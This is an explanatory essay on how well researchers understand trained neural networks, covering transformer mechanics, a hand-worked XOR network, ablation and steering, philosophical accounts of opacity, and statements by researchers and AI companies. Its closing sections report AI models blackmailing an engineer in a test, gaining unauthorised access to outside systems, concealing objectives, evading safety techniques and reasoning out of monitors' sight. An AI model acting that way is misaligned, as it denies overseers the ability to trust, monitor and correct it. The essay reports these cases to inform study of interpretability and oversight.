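# Do researchers understand how large neural networks work, and is not knowing accepted or cultivated?

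## What is known about a trained neural network, and what is not?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called its parameters, or weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets them by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them until the network's outputs are close to the ones its builders want. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known example, and the biggest have trillions of parameters.

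The people who build a neural network can write out the full training procedure and print every resulting parameter, yet they often cannot say how the trained network gets from a question to an answer. People disagree about how wide this gap in understanding is, and about whether researchers merely tolerate it or help to maintain it. A lot is undisputed, though, and knowing how much helps in judging these disagreements.

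### Inside a language model

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

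Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, earlier draft). Each block has two main parts. The attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" can include information from "chicken". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feedforward layer, then processes each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last block, a final step converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

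The neurons are in the MLP layers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and another parameter called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The simplest common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the original 2017 transformer, each token's list had 512 numbers and each MLP layer had 2,048 neurons, so each MLP layer had about 2.1 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters in total.

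Training uses a score called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and moves each parameter a little in that direction. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) showed how to do this efficiently for networks with hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the output. The paper compares gradient descent to walking down the steepest slope of a landscape whose height is the error. In later stages of training, developers adjust the same parameters with other data and other scores, so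 that the model follows instructions and reasons through problems.

The programs that train and run these networks are short. *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* (Scientific American, 2023) reports that the code would fill a few screens. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, 200 lines of Python that contain everything needed to train and run a small GPT-style model. Karpathy says the rest is efficiency. *microgpt demystifying llms*, a blog walkthrough of the file, reports that the loss starts near 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 tokens, and falls to about 2.37, which means the typical probability assigned to the right token rises from about 4% to about 9%. Every step is arithmetic that a patient person could check with a pocket calculator.

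Anyone who has the files can inspect a neural network's code, training procedure, weights and arithmetic. One thing that remains unknown is the procedure the trained weights carry out, meaning what the model does, in terms a person could follow, between reading a question and producing an answer. The philosophers Duede and Davey (2024) make the same distinction in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They note that students in a first machine-learning course write the training algorithm themselves, but nobody can generally state the rules by which the trained network turns inputs into outputs.

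Researchers also don't know why training works as well as it does. Rumelhart and colleagues knew that adding hidden neurons to a network meant training could get stuck at a poor solution that no small change would improve. They reported from experiments that this hardly mattered across a wide range of tasks, but they had no proof. A low loss on the training text also doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on text it has never seen, which is where people use it.

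### Nine numbers

The missing procedure is easier to see in a network small enough to work by hand. Here is a complete one:

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0

These are all the parameters of a three-neuron network that Jurafsky and Martin (2024) use in another draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. There are two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1. Neurons A and B read the inputs, neuron C reads A and B, and C's activation is the output. Each neuron takes three of the nine numbers, two weights and then a bias:

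A = ReLU(1·*x*₁ + 1·*x*₂ + 0)
B = ReLU(1·*x*₁ + 1·*x*₂ − 1)
C = ReLU(1·A − 2·B + 0)

Nothing about the network is hidden at this point. A reader could calculate its output for any input, and still probably could not say what it is for. Running all four cases helps:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | A | B | C (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

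The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. This function is called exclusive-or, and textbooks often use it because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single simple neuron can compute it.

The table shows what the network computes. To explain how, we can say that A counts the inputs that are on, B comes on only when both are, and C takes the count and subtracts two if B is on. This explanation follows from the nine numbers, and the weights look obvious once somebody has stated it. But somebody has to work it out, and there is more than one correct way to put it. Jurafsky and Martin instead say that A and B turn the two mixed inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), into the same pair of activations, which lets C treat them alike.

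Training does not need either description. If C's weight on B were −1 instead of −2, and the other eight numbers were unchanged, the input (1, 1) would give an output of 1 instead of the correct 0. If the loss is the square of the error, its slope with respect to this weight is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight from −1 to −1.2 and lowers the output to 0.8. The next step moves the weight to −1.36, and further steps bring it closer to −2. The calculation never uses the description "both inputs are on". A person who watched every step would have a full record of how the weight got its value but would still have to work out what the weight does.

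Testing a network on every possible input does not show how it works either, because other networks give the same four answers in different ways. Rumelhart and colleagues used only two neurons. Their output neuron receives both inputs directly and is inhibited by a hidden neuron that turns on only when both inputs are on. The network in *xor network*, an interactive teaching page, has two hidden neurons. One turns on when only the first input is on, the other when only the second is on, and the output neuron turns on if either of them does.

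The problem is worse for a language model because nobody can test every input. In the lecture slides *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, Mueller (2026) imagines a program that labels film reviews. It marks "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative, so it seems to understand the reviews to some degree. But it uses only a short word list, in which "great" means positive, "hate" means negative, and so on. It would mislabel "not great", which would reveal how it works, but only if a tester thought to try that phrase.

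### What people mean by "black box"

The philosophers Millière and Buckner say deep networks are often called "black boxes" because of their complex internal structure. People use the phrase for at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

Some people who say they don't know how a model works lack access to it. The makers of closed-weight models keep the parameters private and let customers only send and receive text. Jurafsky and Martin, who wrote the field's standard textbook, say they do not know the details of how such models are trained. The company's own staff can inspect the parameters, and the company could quickly give outsiders the same access by publishing them.

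In other cases, the weights are available but nobody has examined them. This is true of every newly trained model at first, and it was true of the nine numbers above until someone filled in the table. Fixing this takes work, and whether anyone does it depends on money and interest as well as difficulty.

The hardest case is a model whose internals people have studied but still cannot explain, where publishing more files would not help. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares researchers' data to a perfect map of a brain plus an electrode on every cell, and adds that all these numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

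Arguments about black boxes often confuse these situations. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, describes a university event in November 2026 where a physicist asked the audience which groups fully understand modern AI. The answer on the slide was that no one does, because AIs are black boxes. Henry agrees that no one fully understands them but disagrees about the reason. Anyone who has the weights can look inside, Henry argues, but the science of interpreting what they see is young. Henry compares this to the case of a worm with 302 neurons. Nobody calls the worm a black box, even though biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

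It is a good comparison, though not an entirely comforting one. People who study a language model have far better data than people who study the worm, since they also have the exact strength of every connection and can rerun the model as often as they please. Lack of data therefore cannot be what holds them up. As for the youth of the science, Jurafsky and Martin describe the interpretability chapter in their August 2026 release as a stub, about half written. (Their chapter on AI agents does not exist yet at all, so this is a thin sign.)

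### Switching parts off, and pushing them

Researchers test a claim about what part of a network does mainly by altering that part and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

The crudest way to interfere with a network is ablation, which means switching a part off. In the exclusive-or network, fixing neuron B at zero changes the outputs for the four inputs to 0, 1, 1, 2. The network now counts how many inputs are on, as expected if B corrects the count when both are on. In the *xor network* version, switching off a hidden neuron changes the output for one of the two mixed inputs from 1 to 0. Researchers can therefore use ablation to distinguish two networks that no ordinary test could tell apart.

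In language models, the effects of changing an internal component usually appear as shifts in probability. In an example from the lecture slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025), a model completes a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to 17-something, and gives "35" a probability of 0.40. Multiplying the output of one component by zero lowers that probability to 0.15. The drop shows that the component matters to the answer, but not what it contributes. It might encode that wars end after they begin, or only which digits tend to follow "17".

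Steering changes a part's activation instead of silencing it. In the exclusive-or network, adding 1 to B's activation when only one input is on drops the output from 1 to 0, as if both inputs were on. In a language model, researchers more often steer the residual stream, because a single property can be spread over many neurons. Wikipedia's article *Mechanistic interpretability* describes steering as adding or subtracting a direction there. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the stream itself. One simple way to find one is to average the model's activations over texts of one kind, such as cheerful reviews, and subtract the average over gloomy reviews. If adding the result makes the model's writing more cheerful, the direction affects the writing and isn't merely correlated with cheerful text.

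A network can hold information that it never uses, but researchers can test whether it uses the information by editing its activations. In an experiment that Scientific American reported in 2023, Kenneth Li of Harvard and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on millions of games of Othello, written as sequences of moves. They then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to read the first network's activations, and it recovered the positions of the pieces on the board. The first network might not have been using that information, so the researchers ran the probe in reverse to change the activations as though a black piece had become white. The network's moves changed to suit the altered board, which is hard to explain unless it was using the positions of the pieces to choose its moves.

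Both methods can mislead, and ablation is especially hard to interpret when it has little or no effect. Quanta Magazine describes models in which many separate clusters of components do the same job, and cases of "emergent self-repair", in which other components take over the work of a part that researchers have just switched off. A small effect can therefore mean that the part was unimportant or that the rest of the network made up for its loss, as the teaching notes *Causal Interventions* warn. Edits have a similar weakness. Even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes change the model's knowledge of that concept by editing a different place. The notes sensibly advise switching off the suspected backups together with the part under test, but this requires knowing where the backups are, and finding them in a model with billions of parameters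 can be as hard as the original problem.

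## What would count as understanding a neural network?

Ablation and steering give researchers evidence about how a network works, but whether that evidence amounts to understanding depends on what "understanding" means. People who argue about neural networks often use the word in different senses. Philosophers of science were working on this question before chatbots existed, mostly because scientists relied on climate models and other simulations that nobody could follow from start to finish.

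### Opaque to whom?

Many of these philosophers start from a definition by Paul Humphreys. In the 2009 version, which Creel quotes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a particular time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly everything about the process that bears on why it produced the result it did. The time matters because opacity in this sense can go away. The exclusive-or network is opaque to a reader who has only seen its nine parameters, and stops being opaque once the reader works out what each neuron does.

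Humphreys also defined a stronger, "essential" form of opacity, which Ratti (2026) quotes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In this form, a person could never know all the relevant elements because of human nature itself. More work can remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity.

Whether a large language model is essentially opaque depends on which of its elements count as relevant. Philosophers often leave this vague, as Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. If every multiplication counts, the model is essentially opaque. Llama 3.1 405B uses each of its 405 billion parameters about once per token, so a person doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need nearly 13,000 years to produce one token. But a good explanation leaves out most of the arithmetic,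 as "neuron A counts the inputs that are on" does. No definition can establish in advance whether a given model has such an explanation.

People can understand how a computation works even when it is too long for them to check. Duede and Davey give the example of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s by having a computer check 1,834 cases. The computer ran for over a month, and no human can check the result step by step. But Appel and Haken knew exactly what procedure it was following, and could in principle say at any moment which case it had reached and what it was doing there. Duede and Davey argue that if someone trained a neural network to do the same job, we might be able to say which case it was working on, but generally not how it was evaluating that case.

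In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy, which companies and governments often choose for business reasons. The second is that many people lack the technical training to read the systems. The third, in a phrase Creel quotes, is a "mismatch between mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and reasoning on a human scale. Only the third affects an expert who has all the files, and Creel deliberately sets the other two aside.

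In later work, Humphreys described the form this takes in a neural network and called it representational opacity. On Ratti's account, the network's representations are implicit, so someone has to infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. They are also distributed, because many neurons help represent one feature and each neuron helps represent many. In most scientific models, by contrast, one variable stands for one thing, such as temperature. Neuron B in the exclusive-or network also stands for one thing. Humphreys and a co-author, Rafael Alvarado, wondered whether some of a network's representations might be permanently unknowable because they match no familiar concept.

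Hill, a computer science lecturer, argues in the blog post *Bigger than a Blackbox* that the problem lies in our expectations. On this view, we shouldn't expect a network that recognises dogs to contain a neuron for "wet nose", because people may not recognise dogs that way themselves. They could be relying on the gait or the tilt of the head without knowing it. Hill concludes that deep learning is a "white box" whose results we can't force into our own concepts. The point about noses seems right, so failing to find a wet-nose neuron is weak evidence that a network is beyond explanation. But there could still be more to find out, since people can learn unfamiliar concepts, and understanding a dog recogniser might well require a few.

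### Knowing the code, the procedure or the run

Creel proposes dividing transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody will discover this by reading the algorithm or the code. Programs written by hand can lack functional transparency too. Climate modellers keep adding patches that work but have no theoretical motivation, and these patches may change which algorithm the whole model follows.

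The scheme draws on the levels of analysis that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed for studying the brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) summarises the levels as the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For the exclusive-or network, the problem is to report whether exactly one input is on. The procedure is to count the inputs that are on and subtract two if both are. The parts are three neurons with nine parameters, running on some computer. Rumelhart and colleagues' network solves the same problem by a different procedure, so knowing the problem is not enough to know the procedure.

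Researchers know the exact numerical value of every part of a language model. They also know what problem it is trained to solve, at least in the limited sense that they chose a loss that rewards predicting the next token. They mostly don't know the procedure the parts carry out to solve it. Creel similarly argues that, in a small enough image classifier, a person could trace every neuron's response to a picture and correctly predict the network's answer, yet still not know why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed.

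In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person given the input and parameters can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A post hoc explanation gives useful information about a decision after the model has made it, but does not necessarily describe how the model reached it.

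A model can be understandable in one sense and not in another. Lipton notes that nobody can work through a deep enough decision tree by hand, while a compact neural network may be easy to work through, even though engineers often call decision trees interpretable and neural networks not. Examining a model's parts separately can also mislead. In a model that predicts flu from a weighted list of factors, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the list also includes old age, so that weight alone is not a reliable guide to how vaccination affects the risk of flu.

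Creel also objects to simulation as a standard because tracing one input to one output covers only one path through the program, which might be the one that immediately produces an error message.

Post hoc explanations are the riskiest. An earlier version of Lipton's article, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), describes a system in which one model learned to act and a second learned to describe the strategy in words. The researchers trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so it could produce plausible accounts that had little to do with what the first model was doing. Lipton points out that people explain themselves this way too. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to qualities like "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

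### What a network learned, and how it learned it

Florian Boge, another philosopher of science, distinguishes two dimensions of opacity in deep learning. How-opacity concerns how training changes a network in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what the network has learned.

Emily Sullivan thinks that worries about a network's mechanism are overdone when scientists want to use it to understand something in the world. Above all, they need evidence that connects the model to that thing. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* quotes the argument that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". Lipton's article gives an example that helps show why the connection matters. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was correct on its data, presumably because hospitals treated those patients more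 aggressively. A doctor who didn't know about the treatment could read this rule straight off the model, understand it perfectly, and still conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

Ratti reaches a compatible conclusion from cancer research, that opacity hinders some goals but not others. Biologists can't turn a large machine-learning model into an account of how a tumour develops, but they can use it to sort tumours into types and check those types against clinical and laboratory measurements. Neither argument makes the model easier to understand, though, and anyone who wants to predict how it will behave in a new hospital still has a reason to examine its internal workings.

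Stein and Raidl take up the other dimension, how networks learn. They accept that researchers have complete access to the training process, and argue that it is hard to understand anyway, because it is a complex system in the same sense as an ecosystem or the weather. They identify three reasons:

- Training is sensitive to how it starts. In one experiment they cite, changing only the range of the random initial weights changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned with one starting strategy and never settled with a different one.
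- Training involves feedback. The size of each weight's next step depends on all the other weights, and changing that weight alters the next steps of all the others.
- Training is sensitive to the data and its order. Researchers made a change to a single training image that no human eye could see, and the finished network changed its answers on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl apply the standard of "pragmatic understanding" here, which means being able to control a system and anticipate roughly what it will do without calculating it exactly. Practitioners often can't do this for a new training run, and choose many of their settings by trial and error.

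This argument is persuasive about predicting the course of training, but less so about understanding finished networks. Tiny differences can decide where a storm goes, yet a meteorologist can still explain its path the next day. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing them would change how networks learn. They also say that trying to reduce opacity, other than by building interpretable systems from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". That claim needs a further argument that a messy process must produce a messy result. They themselves suggest that a coarser level of description might help.

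### A chip that people already understood

To find out whether their methods work, researchers need to try them on a system whose correct explanation they already know, because they can't learn this from philosophical definitions. Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods this way on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in the Apple I and early Atari games consoles.

Enthusiasts had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed the wiring of all 3,510 transistors, accurately enough for a simulation of the chip to run old games. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulated chip and recorded the state of every transistor and wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They then studied the chip as if it were a brain, analysing its wiring, disabling transistors one at a time, measuring what each transistor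 responded to, and looking for patterns in the recordings as a whole.

They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

The methods found real structure but not this. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into "types", such as those that store information and those that mostly invert a signal, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Jonas and Kording also destroyed the 3,510 transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,565 made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. Losing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others, and a few of these were candidates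 for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors do small jobs such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happened to need a job that another didn't.

Jonas and Kording had complete data and could run any experiment they liked, so their experiment casts doubt on the hope that complete data will be enough. It does not prove that such methods must fail on neural networks. They tested the chip only with whole games, and they say that destroying transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating one simple operation. People who study language models can choose inputs to isolate an operation in roughly this way. On the other hand, engineers designed the chip in modules that make sense to engineers, an advantage that no trained network has.

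### Is the recipe enough?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, propose a more modest standard for understanding. People understand the short program that creates a network and can adapt it to new problems. A compact account of the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, together with a pointer to the data, may be the best understanding available for now.

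Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about whether a system can be compressed into a few rules. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing. People have long tried to condense Go into rules in instructional books, largely without success, and any short list leaves out much that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with broad human abilities to be even harder to compress, because so much of what people know is arbitrary. No principle generates the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. They also report that researchers could not readily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition task below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions.

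*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that the dataset in this recipe is not compact, which raises the question of whether an account of how vision works must include millions of labelled photographs. Lillicrap and Kording more or less accept this objection. They want to separate the principles, which people can communicate, from the data, which they can't.

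A more serious problem is that one recipe can produce many different networks. With different random starting weights, the same code and data might yield any of the exclusive-or networks. Someone who knew only the recipe could not tell which one it had produced, or whether a film-review classifier handles the negation in "not great" or relies on a word list.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out a trained network's computation by studying its internal parts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason to expect a trained network to have structure that can be described concisely. A network that does well on examples it has never seen must have picked up regularities in its training data, and a regularity is by definition something a shorter description can capture. A good explanation of the network should expose that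 structure.

These positions differ less than they seem to. An encyclopaedia is hard to compress, but it doesn't take long to explain how to look something up in one. Similarly, a language model's facts about balloons could be as hard to compress as Lillicrap and Kording think, while a person could still learn how the model stores and retrieves them. They allow for this when they imagine an "intermediate language" in which people could describe a trained network well enough to write one directly, without training. Nobody had such a language in 2019.

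### Four tests

The accounts above suggest four things to check when somebody claims to understand a network or a part of one:

1. Prediction: the claim correctly predicts behaviour on new inputs.
2. Control: people who rely on the claim can change the behaviour in the way they intended.
3. Replacement: they can remove the part, put in something built only from its description, and the network works as well as before.
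4. Coverage: the explanations account for the whole model, and not just a few convenient pieces.

Prediction and control together are close to Stein and Raidl's pragmatic understanding. Jonas and Kording discuss replacement as a standard for understanding brain regions. The coverage test addresses Creel's worry about the single easy path. Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. For example, a training recipe covers the whole model but does not let anyone replace a single neuron.

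How well a claim about a network predicts its behaviour depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training data. Lipton imagines an image classifier whose training photographs contain no orange objects except basketballs. The claim that it recognises basketballs would hold up on any number of further photographs from the same collection, but would fail on a photograph of a pumpkin, which the classifier would mistake for a basketball.

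How well a substitute replaces part of a network is usually a matter of degree, and in a language model the loss is a natural way to measure it. If the substitute raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1, the typical probability the model assigns to the right token falls from about 13.5% to 12.2%. Whether that drop counts as small depends on how much of the model the substitute replaces.

A claim can pass the prediction test on every possible input and still fail replacement. Take neuron A from the exclusive-or network, which adds up the two inputs, and connect it to a new output neuron, D = ReLU(A − 1). D comes on only when both inputs are on. Now suppose a researcher describes A as "the neuron that turns on when at least one input is on". This correctly predicts whether A is on in all four cases. A substitute built from the description outputs 1 when at least one input is on and 0 otherwise:

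| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | A | D | Substitute for A | D with the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the substitute in place, D never comes on. The description was true, but it left out how strongly A responds, which D depends on. The same substitute doesn't change the output of the original exclusive-or network, because neuron C subtracts two when both inputs are on and ReLU turns the resulting −1 into 0. So a researcher has to check how the rest of the network uses A's output to tell whether the description is good enough.

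## What do researchers say they understand?

In January 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". A few months later Hill replied on the magazine's blog that "we know exactly how deep learning works". Both can be right, because Welsh was writing about trained models and Hill mostly about the method that produces them.

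In public disagreements about neural networks, speakers rarely make clear whether they are talking about the training procedure, the reasons training succeeds, one particular answer or the finished model as a whole. Sorting their statements by subject removes some of the disagreements and makes a few sharper.

### The procedure and what comes out of it

Researchers on both sides treat the training procedure as understood. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, often says how little anyone understands these models. Yet his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, takes it for granted that developers choose the architecture, the type of data and the training algorithm. He compares them to gardeners, who pick the species and supply the water and the trellis but can't predict the exact shape of the plant. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, made the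 same comparison in Quanta Magazine that month, saying that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

Hill would probably accept all of this, but calls the search for meaningful neurons, such as one for "wet nose", misguided. Hill points out that Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and that nobody would expect to find those four in a trained network.

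Researchers can check whether such neurons exist. According to Amodei, between 2014 and 2020 they found neurons in image networks that detected cars and others that detected wheels, and traced how the car neuron responds to wheels below the body of a car. His own team later found a few neurons like this in language models, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

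In 2017, the blog Bayesian Investor made a more careful case against the phrase "black box", arguing that a trained network, like a tax code, is hard to understand mainly because it encodes so much complicated information. Anyone can write out the reason for a network's decision as a long sum of weighted factors, perhaps with more than a thousand terms. People reject such explanations because they want one that avoids arbitrary-looking numbers, fits in working memory and uses ordinary language without losing any information. Meeting some of these demands may be as hard as building human-level AI.

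The author and Amodei disagree about expectations, but both accept that the arithmetic is available and that a short explanation usually isn't. The author thinks a prisoner denied parole by a network could be shown that every factor in the sum was fairly sensible. But as with the exclusive-or network, a person can read every number without seeing what the numbers do together.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, went further in October 2026, arguing in a 26,000-word post that finished networks may be easier to understand than people thought. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism. Cammarata's claim contradicts Welsh, unlike Hill's sentence about deep learning.

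### Why training succeeds

People can know a procedure fully and still not know why it works. MIT Technology Review's March 2024 article *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* collected the views of several people who study this question. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple, recalled asking as a student why training produces such capable models and hearing that there were no good answers.

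Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, said theory was far behind what the models can do. He found it "very mysterious" that they can learn language at all, and compared the field's recipes to alchemy. Daniel Hsu of Columbia University said researchers had better intuitions than before but were still far from a full explanation. Chiyuan Zhang co-wrote the 2016 paper *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* and republished it in 2021 with "Still" added to the title. He answered "Kind of yes and no" when asked whether the title held in 2024.

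None of this conflicts with Hill, who was not talking about why training succeeds. Theorists do disagree about which tools are needed to explain that success. Belkin thinks the success of language models shows that something fundamental was missing from the theory. Alicia Curth, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, thinks large models seem to break the rules of classical statistics only because researchers measure their complexity by counting parameters. With a better measure, she argues, the existing mathematics may be enough. She and Belkin agree that nobody has finished an explanation, and she says plenty remains unexplained about what happens as models grow.

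A reporter could quote Belkin accurately to show either that researchers understand something about large neural networks or that they understand nothing. He told the magazine that "obviously, we're not completely ignorant", but he also said, laughing, that once people had built models that could speak 100 languages, "okay, we understand nothing at all."

### Why a model gave one answer

The best-known admissions of ignorance are about why a model gives a particular answer. Amodei writes that when a model summarises a financial document, researchers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it chooses certain words over others or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

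The qualifier "specific or precise" matters because part of the essay's remainder lists what his company has found out. Its researchers had identified more than 30 million features (properties of the input that a network represents internally) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case they had found about 3% at most. They had also traced only a small number of the circuits that connect features into a computation. Such a definite estimate of coverage is unusual, although it depends on a guess about the total.

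Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is often quoted as holding the same view. At a summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic asked him whether OpenAI had solved the problem of understanding what happens inside its models. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he replied, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." The Axios column *Behind the Curtain* quoted this remark in June 2025 as evidence that the heads of the largest AI companies all agree their models are black boxes.

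But Thompson then asked whether this was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models, and Altman did not think so. He said that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet people can see that Thompson follows rules and can ask him to explain what he thinks. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems is "extremely well characterized". Across both answers, Altman was claiming that OpenAI could pass the prediction test without knowing the mechanism.

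Amodei disagrees with Altman about this. He argues that because nobody can see the mechanisms, developers "cannot meaningfully predict" whether a model will take harmful actions they never intended, and so they struggle to rule such actions out. He doesn't think testing solves the problem, since a deceptive model might behave well during the tests. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher whom VentureBeat interviewed for *The interpretable AI playbook*, holds a view closer to Altman's. He values interpretability but warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals.

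The record since 2024 favours Amodei on the narrow question of prediction. Axios reported that Anthropic was unsure why Claude, in a safety test with fictional emails, had threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). These were not Altman's models, and his claim may have been closer to the truth for the earlier generation he was discussing. But MIT Technology Review reported at the time that many of GPT-4's abilities had surprised its developers.

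### What companies disclose about their own models

Interviews and essays are loose evidence. In 2026 companies also made statements about particular models in formal documents, where a careless sentence costs more.

In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses whether its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It grades its conclusions by likelihood. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour and that nobody has noticed, based on experience with earlier models, study of the training process and alignment tests. Under limitations, it acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests as tests more often, than it believes. This reasoning suggests that Anthropic knows its models mostly from the outside,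 since it would have less need to argue from earlier models if it could read a model's procedure directly.

The report also covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities. The company was therefore unsure how capable its model was, which is a separate problem from not knowing how the model reaches its answers.

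Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before offering shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company tells investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". According to Mills, the company also warns in the filing that models working on their own may act faster than human reviewers can check.

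In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave firmer evidence of a decline. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In at least this respect, both companies have found their newer models harder to follow than their older ones.

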